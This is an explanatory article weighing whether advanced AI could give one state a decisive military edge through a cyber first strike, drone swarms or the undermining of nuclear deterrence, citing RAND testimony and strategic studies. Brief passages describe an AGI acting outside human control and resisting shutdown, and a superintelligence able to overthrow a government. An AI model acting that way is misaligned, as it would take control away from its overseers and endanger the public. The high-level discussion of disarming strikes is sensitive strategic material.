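# AI wonder weapons: could a cyber first strike or a drone swarm give one state a decisive military advantage?

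## What is meant by an AI wonder weapon

An AI wonder weapon is a hypothetical military capability, made possible by advanced artificial intelligence, that would arrive suddenly and by itself give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals. No state is known to have one, and strategists disagree about whether any state could develop one. The answer affects how fast governments should race to build advanced AI and how much they should fear a rival that builds it first.

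The usual example is a cyber attack. Jim Mitre, who directs work on global and emerging risks at the American non-profit research organisation RAND, described it to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 March 2025 in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a leading AI lab announced a model that could supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. An AI system might become so good at finding and using vulnerabilities (flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use) in a rival's cyber defences that its owner could open a conflict with what Mitre called a "splendid first cyber strike", one that "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike".

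In Mitre's example, the victim loses the ability to hit back through computers, but Mitre did not say that it also loses its missiles or submarines. He said that such a weapon could upset the military balance "in key theaters", meaning particular regions where rival forces face each other, which is far short of dominating the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, includes a broader version: cyber warfare that might disable a rival's "retaliatory capabilities", not limited to cyber ones. Such a weapon would have to disable nuclear forces too, so evidence for Mitre's version is not necessarily evidence for the broader one.

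The phrase "wonder weapon" translates *Wunderwaffe*, the Nazi propaganda ministry's name for the revolutionary weapons it promised during the Second World War. Most never got beyond prototypes or came too late and in numbers too small to matter much. German speakers now mostly use the word ironically, for a supposed cure-all.

### A sudden weapon or a systemic shift

Mitre's testimony condensed a paper of the same title that he published in February 2025 with Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Mitre and Predd define in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks". In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each use their own definition, and most of these also require the system to work with some autonomy.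 Autonomy matters for military purposes because it separates a system that can run an operation from one that only gives advice when asked.

Mitre and Predd see five problems for national security in AGI:

- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon.
- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the balance of power between states as their armed forces take it up.
- **Empowered non-experts.** AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons, although, as Mitre told the senators, knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building it.
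- **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act on its own account in the world, outside human control, and resist attempts to switch it off.
- **Instability.** The pursuit of AGI might push states towards arms build-ups or pre-emptive attack, whether or not their beliefs about each other's progress are correct.

In a June 2025 talk to SMA, a US military analysis programme, Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems may make another worse, according to SMA's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). His advice to the Senate suggests how. He urged the government to look for "potential pathways to wonder weapon" and to let military operators experiment with AI, according to *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), the official record of the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing. That is sensible preparation against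 surprise, but Beijing could also see it as a search for a first strike.

Cyber attack is only one possible wonder weapon. In his talk, Mitre also mentioned a tool that could accurately predict the outcomes of complex situations, and added that no such tools existed. Amadori and colleagues drew up a longer list from Mitre and Predd's paper and from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It includes new weapons of mass destruction, defences good enough to stop a nuclear attack, "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy, and drone swarms. Strictly, a drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves, which requires much AI. News reports often also use the term for a large salvo, such as a thousand drones flying at the same target without communicating, which does not.

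Mitre described the systemic shift through three contests in military planning. Forces that hide compete with sensors that look for them. Small numbers of precise weapons compete with large numbers of cheap ones. And armed forces must choose between centralised and decentralised command and control, meaning the people, communications and computers through which a military gives and receives orders. AGI could change the balance in any of these contests without any one device deciding a war. The states that could pay for the technology and reorganise themselves around it, an ability known as adoption capacity, would gain. Mitre took this seriously because, he said, adopting a technology has tended to matter more than inventing it, and he cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz's work on how military innovations spread.

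The same witness raised both possibilities, and they call for different preparations. If a wonder weapon is coming, the outcome depends on which state has the best model, how well it guards the secret, and perhaps whether it is three months ahead or behind. If the change is a systemic shift, a three-month lead matters little, while procurement rules, training and generals' willingness to give up old habits matter a great deal. Another witness, Dan Tadross of Scale AI, told the senators that "if we just bolt AI onto an existing process", much of the benefit disappears. Scale AI sells AI to the Pentagon, so Tadross had an interest in urging it to change how it works, but the point doesn't depend on who made it. Mitre leaned the same way in his last answer. He compared armed forces to companies and said that those that embrace AI across the board would probably have a significant advantage over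 those that do not.

Which of the two descriptions fits AI better is the main question in dispute.

### How much an advantage must do to be decisive

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that a rival can neither resist effectively nor retaliate severely enough to deter an attack. The definition includes retaliation because a state that was certain to win a war might still not dare to start it, given the harm the loser could do before its defeat.

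The vocabulary for this comes from nuclear strategy. A first strike is an opening attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them, and strategists call it "splendid" if the victim cannot strike back. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might win a war with China but would not risk the destruction of even one major American city to do so. An attack that disabled nine in ten of a rival's nuclear weapons would therefore probably still fail, because the rival could retaliate with the rest.

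Katzke and Futerman name two conditions that advanced AI would have to meet to give anyone a decisive military advantage. First, the leap in capability must be extremely fast, because if it is gradual, rivals can build their own systems and keep up, or interfere with the leader's project before it matures. Second, the new capability must undermine existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. They argue that the case for racing has to assume AI will meet these conditions, which they don't themselves claim, and that on the same assumptions a race would be extremely dangerous.

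By that standard, the cyber strike Mitre describes would not be decisive against a nuclear power, because the only thing it is certain to remove is the victim's ability to retaliate by cyber means. It could still be decisive against a state without nuclear weapons, or in a regional conflict where neither side thinks the stakes justify nuclear war. Much of the disagreement about wonder weapons goes away once the parties specify which state is being attacked.

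They also need to say which AI they mean. Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because it is the clearest case for a decisive advantage. Mitre's scenario requires much less, only a very large number of very good programmers. An argument that holds for superintelligence may fail for AGI, and some of the dangers people attribute to AGI could come earlier, from systems that are superhuman at one thing. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

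### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about AI and war tend to slide between three claims, and evidence for one often ends up supporting another.

The most modest claim is that AI will matter greatly in war. Prominent sceptics of wonder weapons accept this, including Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he expects AGI to give its owner real military advantages, and he expects a widening gap between armed forces that use AI well and those that do not. But he doubts that these advantages would break the existing pattern of war between major powers.

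Showing that an AI breakthrough would be decisive takes much more than showing that it matters. If an AI system found ten times as many software flaws as the best human team, it would matter in cyber conflict. But it would disarm a rival only if the flaws were in systems the rival cannot fight without, the attacker could reach all of those systems at about the same moment, and the rival, perhaps using a similar AI, had not already fixed the flaws. Some of the systems will be behind an air gap, meaning they are physically separated from outside networks. Weisiger writes that even an AGI would have "no reliable way" around one. Attackers have crossed air gaps before, but an attack that has to be complete cannot depend on methods that work only some of the time.

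The claim that the first state to reach AGI will be the one that gains has weaknesses, even if AGI does transform war. Companies are building the technology, as Mitre reminded the senators, so a firm may well reach AGI first, and a government would still have to turn the firm's product into military power. It may also be unclear when AGI has arrived. The think tank CNAS (2026) divides the contest between the United States and China into four phases, in which both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. It warns that these phases could blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". Even a real lead may not last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes two views of the economics. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the early advantage disappears. In the other, AGI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies such as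 electricity, which improve many activities and take decades to spread, and lets the leader entrench itself permanently. According to RAND, the debate has relied on competing intuitions, with no shared way to tell a temporary gain from one that reinforces itself.

Someone could hold either of the two stronger claims without the other. A breakthrough might be decisive but go to the second state to reach AGI, because that state turned it into a weapon sooner. Or the first state to reach AGI might build an unbeatable lead over fifteen years through its factories and laboratories, without any wonder weapon. Even careful accounts blur these claims. SMA's summary of Mitre's talk explains the systemic shift by saying that a nation which successfully adopts AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage "as the first adopter". This combines adoption, decisiveness and being first, although the first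 state to adopt a technology well need not be the first to have it.

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into doctrines that show which of the claims people usually hold together. Proponents of the dominance doctrine accept all three, with superintelligence in the place of AGI. Proponents of the replacement doctrine accept that AI will take over much of the work that people now do, but deny that it will yield a military technology with which one actor can prevail over everyone else. Amadori and colleagues admit that the boundaries between doctrines are not sharp and that many experts hedge.

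### Evidence about a weapon that does not exist

No one has built an AI wonder weapon, so there is none to test. A splendid first strike would be hard to test even if the means existed, because the only full trial is the attack itself. In his reply to the wonder-weapon idea in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon counts this among the obstacles an attacker would face. It also means that analysts have to work from indirect evidence.

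Some of that evidence is theoretical. Analysts can use theory to establish what a disarming attack would have to achieve and what a defender could do to spoil it, but not how capable a future system will be. Mathematical models of drone warfare can describe swarms larger than any that has flown, but they have a similar limit because their results depend on the modeller's assumptions about each drone and each defender.

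Tests of AI systems come closest to measuring the capability itself, but they go out of date within months and take place under easier conditions than war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI has done well in commerce because commerce supplies plentiful data, many chances to train and a working legal order. War is confused, rare and lawless, so success in commerce may be a poor guide to success in war. AI has improved enormously since 2023, but that alone does not refute the argument, which concerns the conditions AI works under rather than the quality of any particular model. The argument would be weaker if newer systems could handle a situation with far less experience of it.

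The records of cyber operations and drone combat come from real conflicts, with opponents who were trying to win. Weisiger observes that no cyber attack has yet disabled a society as people once feared, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use whatever it had. Weisiger also notes that both sides there have answered drones with jamming and plain netting. These cases are good evidence of how defenders adapt, but they mostly involve human hackers and pilots. Military history has many more cases of invention and adoption, but none involves a technology that might improve itself. Anyone who believes in wonder weapons can therefore reply that AI will break the pattern, and the pattern alone cannot prove them wrong. Figures on how quickly armed forces are adopting AI today show which are well placed for a systemic shift, but they are little help in judging whether a sudden weapon would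 make that preparation irrelevant.

War games and surveys of experts measure beliefs about the weapon, and those beliefs can do damage even if they are false. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, so the fear that a rival is close to a disarming strike could prompt an attack to prevent it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see serious risks for the United States in an all-out race based on the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. Officials would want to check such an expectation before acting on it. In the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants discussed what would follow if China reached AGI before an American company did. They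 wanted the government to have a quick way of judging whether the advantage would last.

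## The argument that a lead in AI could become decisive

The expectation that the first state to build advanced AI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage owes much to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that after OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it. The fund gave him a financial interest in the forecast. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected AGI to then speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later.

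Aschenbrenner makes the military case in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*, mainly using the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but it destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He argues that billions of automated scientists could do that much military research very quickly, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might matter as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

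The Gulf War is good evidence of what a technological lead can do once an army has the weapons and knows how to use them. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent many years designing, building and training with its guided bombs and stealth aircraft. Aschenbrenner has to assume that AI would speed up the building and training as well as the research.

He also makes the bolder claim that if AI research accelerates sharply, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because in that time one side might go from roughly human-level systems to substantially superhuman ones. Having those systems might be enough even before anyone had deployed them widely. He suggests hacking that could shut down older militaries, small drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader, and new biological weapons. He thinks superintelligence could probably defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Better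 sensors might find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each incoming warhead. He gives no timetable for any of these devices.

### Superweapons that leave nuclear deterrence intact, and superweapons that do not

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then the head of Scale AI. It divides the advantage such weapons could give a state into two tiers. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would end nuclear deterrence and leave rivals at the state's mercy.

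Their examples of subnuclear weapons are a cyber weapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. To illustrate strategic monopoly, they imagine a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI that pinpoints every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

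Cyber attack and drones, two of the leading proponents' favourite examples, are therefore in the lower tier. Aschenbrenner disagrees about drones, since he imagines them attacking nuclear forces directly. A weapon's tier depends partly on its target. A cyber weapon that could reliably disable nuclear command and control would belong in the upper tier, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe one aimed at infrastructure.

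Their broadest claim does not depend on any device in the list. They write that superintelligence would speed up all future military innovation, and that its sole owner might overwhelm other states as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They also allow for superweapons that nobody can yet foresee. Showing that the oceans will stay opaque would therefore not refute this claim. Because nobody can assess a weapon they cannot describe, the claim is hard to either support or refute.

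Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the opposite policy conclusion from the same argument, and expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to winning.

### What would have to go right

Both accounts rely on the same chain of events:

1. AI speeds up AI research. For this, AI systems must be able to do most of the research themselves, with enough computing power to test their ideas.
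2. The leader pulls away. Rivals must be unable to match its progress, steal its models or interrupt its work.
3. The lead yields a new weapon. The laws of physics must allow one, and a shortage of ideas must be the main reason that nobody has it yet.
4. The leader builds the weapon in time and in secret, before rivals catch up and without alarming them into action.
5. The weapon removes the rival's ability to retaliate, which against a nuclear power is the hardest part.

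If each of these steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all of them happening would be about one in three, so someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. These numbers are only an illustration, and a very fast start would make the later steps more likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the start of the chain with an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which in theory do the work of a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that progress would go a million times faster, but point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They call this an "intelligence recursion", a term they reserve for research that runs without people, unlike today's AI-assisted research.

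Suppose the leader's AI starts working at ten times the old pace, and a rival is three months behind. By the time the rival reaches the same starting point, the leader has made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old pace. Amadori and colleagues report that proponents of the dominance doctrine expect such a gap to keep growing. The gap in capability might grow, but if the rival goes through the same acceleration, it still reaches every level three months after the leader did. The leader has to design, build and use its weapon within those three months, or use its early advantage to stop the rival from following. Much therefore depends on how long a weapon takes to build.

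Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, and they explain why AGI might not provide one. A state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, whoever built it first, and that could be as gradual as the Industrial Revolution.

They also doubt that a state could hide the project, given the computing and staff it would need. If it can't, it faces a danger that better technology doesn't remove, because the more certain a decisive advantage looks, the more reason a nuclear-armed rival has to attack the data centres before the work is finished. In their analysis, a race avoids that danger only if rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can win. If rivals have good reason to think they can win, the leader's victory is not assured.

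It is also uncertain whether a state could turn an AI lead into a weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats this as one of several separate difficulties for an American national AI project, and lists how the project might overcome it as an open research question. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, so they are not playing down its power.

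### Whether a leader can stay ahead

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) focuses on whether a leader could get far enough ahead. Proponents of a race seem to imagine some level of capability at which AI defeats everyone with a weaker system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that no such level exists and that the outcome depends on the size of the lead. For example, an AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

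Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a large lead may be hard to get. More data and computing power may bring diminishing returns, so that advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is known as distillation, or steal the better model. On a five-level security scale, where level five means protection from the best-resourced state hackers, AI companies are generally rated at two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a quick improvement to four or five is very unlikely.

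Aschenbrenner agrees with much of this. He wrote that security at American labs was so weak that China could easily infiltrate them, and that stealing an automated researcher would let China accelerate its own AI research. He also expected that China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States. He therefore argued that a lead would be decisive if someone could keep it, but he was far from sure that anyone would. A theft could cut a one-year lead to a few weeks, though it would not necessarily end the lead, because the thief gets only the version of the model that existed that day and still needs the chips to run it.

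Public evidence from 2026 shows the leader's rivals close behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models has answered better. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and that of the Chinese company Alibaba 1,449. By the Elo formula used in chess, voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58 per cent of the time. These ratings don't measure military potential. Votes on everyday answers may miss large differences on hard problems, and the ranking excludes labs' unreleased models. Still, anyone who believes that a lead will grow by itself has to explain why this had not yet happened among publicly available models.

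Manufacturing is another obstacle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose study of general-purpose technologies gives little reason to expect AI to bring quick military dominance. If military strength depends on having many weapons such as drones, slow progress in robotics will hold back even a state with excellent software.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if AI progress accelerated enough to overcome these obstacles, a state would have an advantage only while it controlled its AI, and that very fast development makes losing control more likely. They do not regard any of their objections as conclusive. For example, AI might help labs protect themselves against theft.

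### What 2026 has added

Measurements now support the claim that AI speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to study Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

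Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

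Anthropic reports in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did none of the work entirely without people, according to a Chinese news report on the figures, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models investigate and grade Claude's part in them. The rise is so steep that moderate grading errors would not change the overall trend, but the exact share is less reliable.

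Figures for code are higher still but less informative. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* warns that the gain in productivity is unclear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a lower share and reports that human review has become the constraint. Engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. When one part of a process gets faster, the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed. If writing code took half of the staff's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the work would go only twice as fast.

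A doubled pace supports the first part of the argument, but it is well short of the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their example. At double speed, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the ordinary pace.

Forecasters who have seen these numbers disagree about what comes next. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, Patel interviewed the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo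 at more than 50 per cent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

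Even Erdil's 20 per cent is far too high for a defence ministry to ignore. But Erdil and Kokotajlo were estimating how capable AI will become, so someone could accept Kokotajlo's figure and still think that three companies in two countries will reach that level within weeks of each other.

### From proofs to weapons

Patel changed his mind in large part because of AI's progress in mathematics. He recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

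Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI does best: persistent work on well-defined problems, with ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. A lab can measure whether a new training method works without understanding why. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. That reply is fair for AI research, although an experiment in training a model uses scarce computing power, whereas checking a proof uses very little.

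The step from mathematics to weapons is much longer. A proof is finished once someone has checked it, but the owner of a weapon design still has to get materials, build a prototype, find out why it fails, set up production and train people to use the weapon. Even a brilliant new method of detecting submarines needs sensors across a large area of ocean. The opponent also reacts. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that today's models lack basic abilities to learn and that this limits their productivity. The limit would matter in a weapons programme, where trials are slow and expensive and engineers must learn a lot from a few of them.

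AI's progress in mathematics shows how quickly an ability can go from poor to superhuman. That should worry a government that expects plenty of warning because progress has always been gradual. But the intermediate stages were public, so anyone watching could see the trend, though not how far it would get by a given date.

### Why a cyber weapon fits better than a drone swarm

Finding flaws in software is more like proving theorems than building submarine detectors, because an AI can try an idea on a copy of the software and quickly learn whether it works. The resulting weapon is also software, so its owner can copy it at almost no cost and needs no factory or test range that a satellite might photograph. Cyberweapons are therefore probably more likely than other weapons to go from idea to use within a lead of a few months. Hacking is also Aschenbrenner's first example of what new superintelligences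 might do before anyone had deployed them broadly.

AI might write the software that coordinates a drone swarm just as fast, but someone still has to make the drones, including their motors, batteries and explosives, and bring them within range of their targets. Aschenbrenner's billions of drones would come from robot factories that build more robot factories. He thinks the wider industrial boom might take up to a decade to leave rivals far behind. It would be hard to keep such a build-up secret, or to stay ahead in AI, for a decade. A state that already had a huge drone fleet could install better software on it much sooner, but part of its advantage would then come from having bought the drones in time, which is a matter of adoption capacity.

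The difficulties with the cyber weapon come later, when it has to disarm the victim. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe such a weapon, expect a rival's nuclear deterrent to survive it.

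## Theoretical reasons why a major power is hard to disarm

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon explains why he expects nuclear deterrence to survive advanced AI. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection, which RAND published in September 2025. Fearon intends his argument to apply to AI from today's models to superintelligence.

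Fearon objects that if people can credit AI with any power that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats, and no policy could protect against them all. He asks instead what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict a coin toss that a general makes in a closed room, because it would lack the information. It also could not reliably forecast events that depend on countless human decisions, such as whether a particular war would turn nuclear. This doesn't rule out the unforeseen superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues allow for, but it puts some limits on them. Fearon also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or the people who control its missiles.

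### What nuclear weapons change

Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons, though enormously destructive, were revolutionary because a state could use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. A state losing on the battlefield can still do this, provided its weapons can survive an attack.

North Korea shows how well nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. It has less than half as many people as South Korea and 2 per cent as many as China, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before the nuclear age, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even by the United States, which has thousands more warheads and has still failed to make it stop developing its own. Fearon argues that if such large advantages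 in wealth and numbers give so little leverage, the economic growth that AGI might bring would not give much either.

Nuclear-armed states can still fight each other. Fearon compares a conflict between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the winner, and one between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. Deterrence should therefore be most dependable when a state's survival is at stake, and less dependable in a dispute over less important territory.

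To avoid nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy or disable its rival's nuclear forces before they fired, or stop nearly everything they fired. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

### Every weapon at once, with no rehearsal

Nuclear powers spread out their weapons so that no single method of attack can reach them all. The United States has bombers and keeps missiles in silos and on submarines. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks. Fearon also lists bombers that are already in the air and buried stocks of weapons that crews could load later. An attacker has to disable all of these at nearly the same time, because whatever it misses can be used to fire back.

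Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed each of these forces in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other, and a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. AI might help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. But Winter-Levy cited a paper in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

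Truck-mounted missiles look more vulnerable. They move in short bursts, often at night or under cloud, and hide in tunnels and under bridges or nets. But the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. In most public models of an attack on these missiles, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be with nuclear warheads, so an AI that made that area much smaller would help a great deal, even if it couldn't find the truck's exact location.

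The attacker also cannot practise. Fearon contrasts a disarming strike with a national air traffic system, which is also complex but runs every day, so its operators can find and correct faults. A strike happens only once, and it involves thousands of uncertain steps that depend on sensors, missiles and the people who operate them. The attacker can simulate it, but the simulation depends on guesses about forces that the rival keeps secret. AI might improve the simulation, but the attacker would have trouble telling whether it had. A leader might therefore never order a strike that would have succeeded, because no adviser could honestly say that it would work.

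A simple example illustrates how reliable the attack would have to be. Suppose there are 200 targets, and success or failure against one does not affect the others. The chance of destroying all of them is the chance of destroying any one, raised to the 200th power.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
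| 99.995% | 0.01 | 99% |

Even at 99.9 per cent, which would be extraordinary for any weapon in combat, the attacker runs nearly a one-in-five risk that something survives.

An attacker might accept a few survivors, but experts disagree about how many, which is a political question. As Winter-Levy describes the debate, most academic theorists think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do too much damage. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the example, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target would leave at most two survivors about two-thirds of the time. But if one of those survivors is a submarine with 200 warheads, the attacker could lose far more than two cities.

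The number of hidden targets also depends on when the attack comes. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons, and that most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. In a surprise attack in peacetime, the attacker would know where nearly everything was except a handful of submarines. If there were five, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of sinking each, it would have a 95 per cent chance of sinking them all. This seriously challenges the idea that an attacker must search for hundreds of hidden weapons. But the attacker would still need that 99 per cent chance against each submarine, and would have to hit everything else before the victim's leaders could order a launch. If the victim became suspicious and sent its trucks and submarines out, the attacker would lose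 this opportunity.

### A flaw that every system shares

The calculation assumes that each target survives or fails independently of the others, but this might not hold for a cyber attack. A disarming cyber strike would have its best chance of success if all 200 systems ran the same software with the same flaw, because an attacker who could disable one might be able to disable them all. If so, the chance of disabling all 200 would be the same as the chance of disabling one.

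An attack that relies on a shared flaw also fails more completely if it fails. Suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of disabling everything. There is then a 30 per cent chance that it disables nothing, perhaps because the rival repaired the flaw a week earlier, and the attacker may have revealed its intentions to a fully armed nuclear power.

A defender can protect itself by using varied systems. As an illustration, if it divided its forces among four kinds of system with no flaw in common, and the attacker had a 70 per cent chance against each kind, all four attacks would succeed together only 24 per cent of the time. With ten kinds, the figure would be about 3 per cent. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that American nuclear command and control includes more than 150 systems, among them satellites, radars and command posts. Winter-Levy added that nuclear powers use different software and radio frequencies,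 and in places perhaps no digital technology at all. However, these systems are not necessarily independent. Two of them may share a component or a supplier, and Lalwani said that many parts of the network are already vulnerable to attack. A defender would have to look for what its systems have in common, ideally before a rival could use AI to find it.

Even if the attack worked, its effect would probably be temporary. Fearon notes that disabling a rival's command and communications leaves its weapons intact, and that the rival will try to restore contact with them. To remove the threat, the attacker must physically destroy the weapons or overthrow the government while the network is down, so it still has to find the submarines and trucks. Malware that damages the weapons themselves could have longer effects, and Fearon grants that repairs might in principle take a long time. Winter-Levy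 sees a cyber attack as a way to gain time for the rest of a first strike.

Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may order the commander to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, intended to trigger retaliation automatically if the national command was lost. An attack on the command systems of a country with such arrangements could trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

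Cyberattacks are no easier to test. Winter-Levy pointed out that an attacker cannot test its malware on a rival's real nuclear network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. The attacker would have to use a replica, which can be no more accurate than its knowledge of one of the most secret and best-protected networks in the world.

### What a threatened state can do in reply

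The argument so far assumes that the target state does not respond to the threat. Fearon is confident that a major power would be hard to disarm in large part because the target would respond, and because many of the possible countermeasures do not require AGI.

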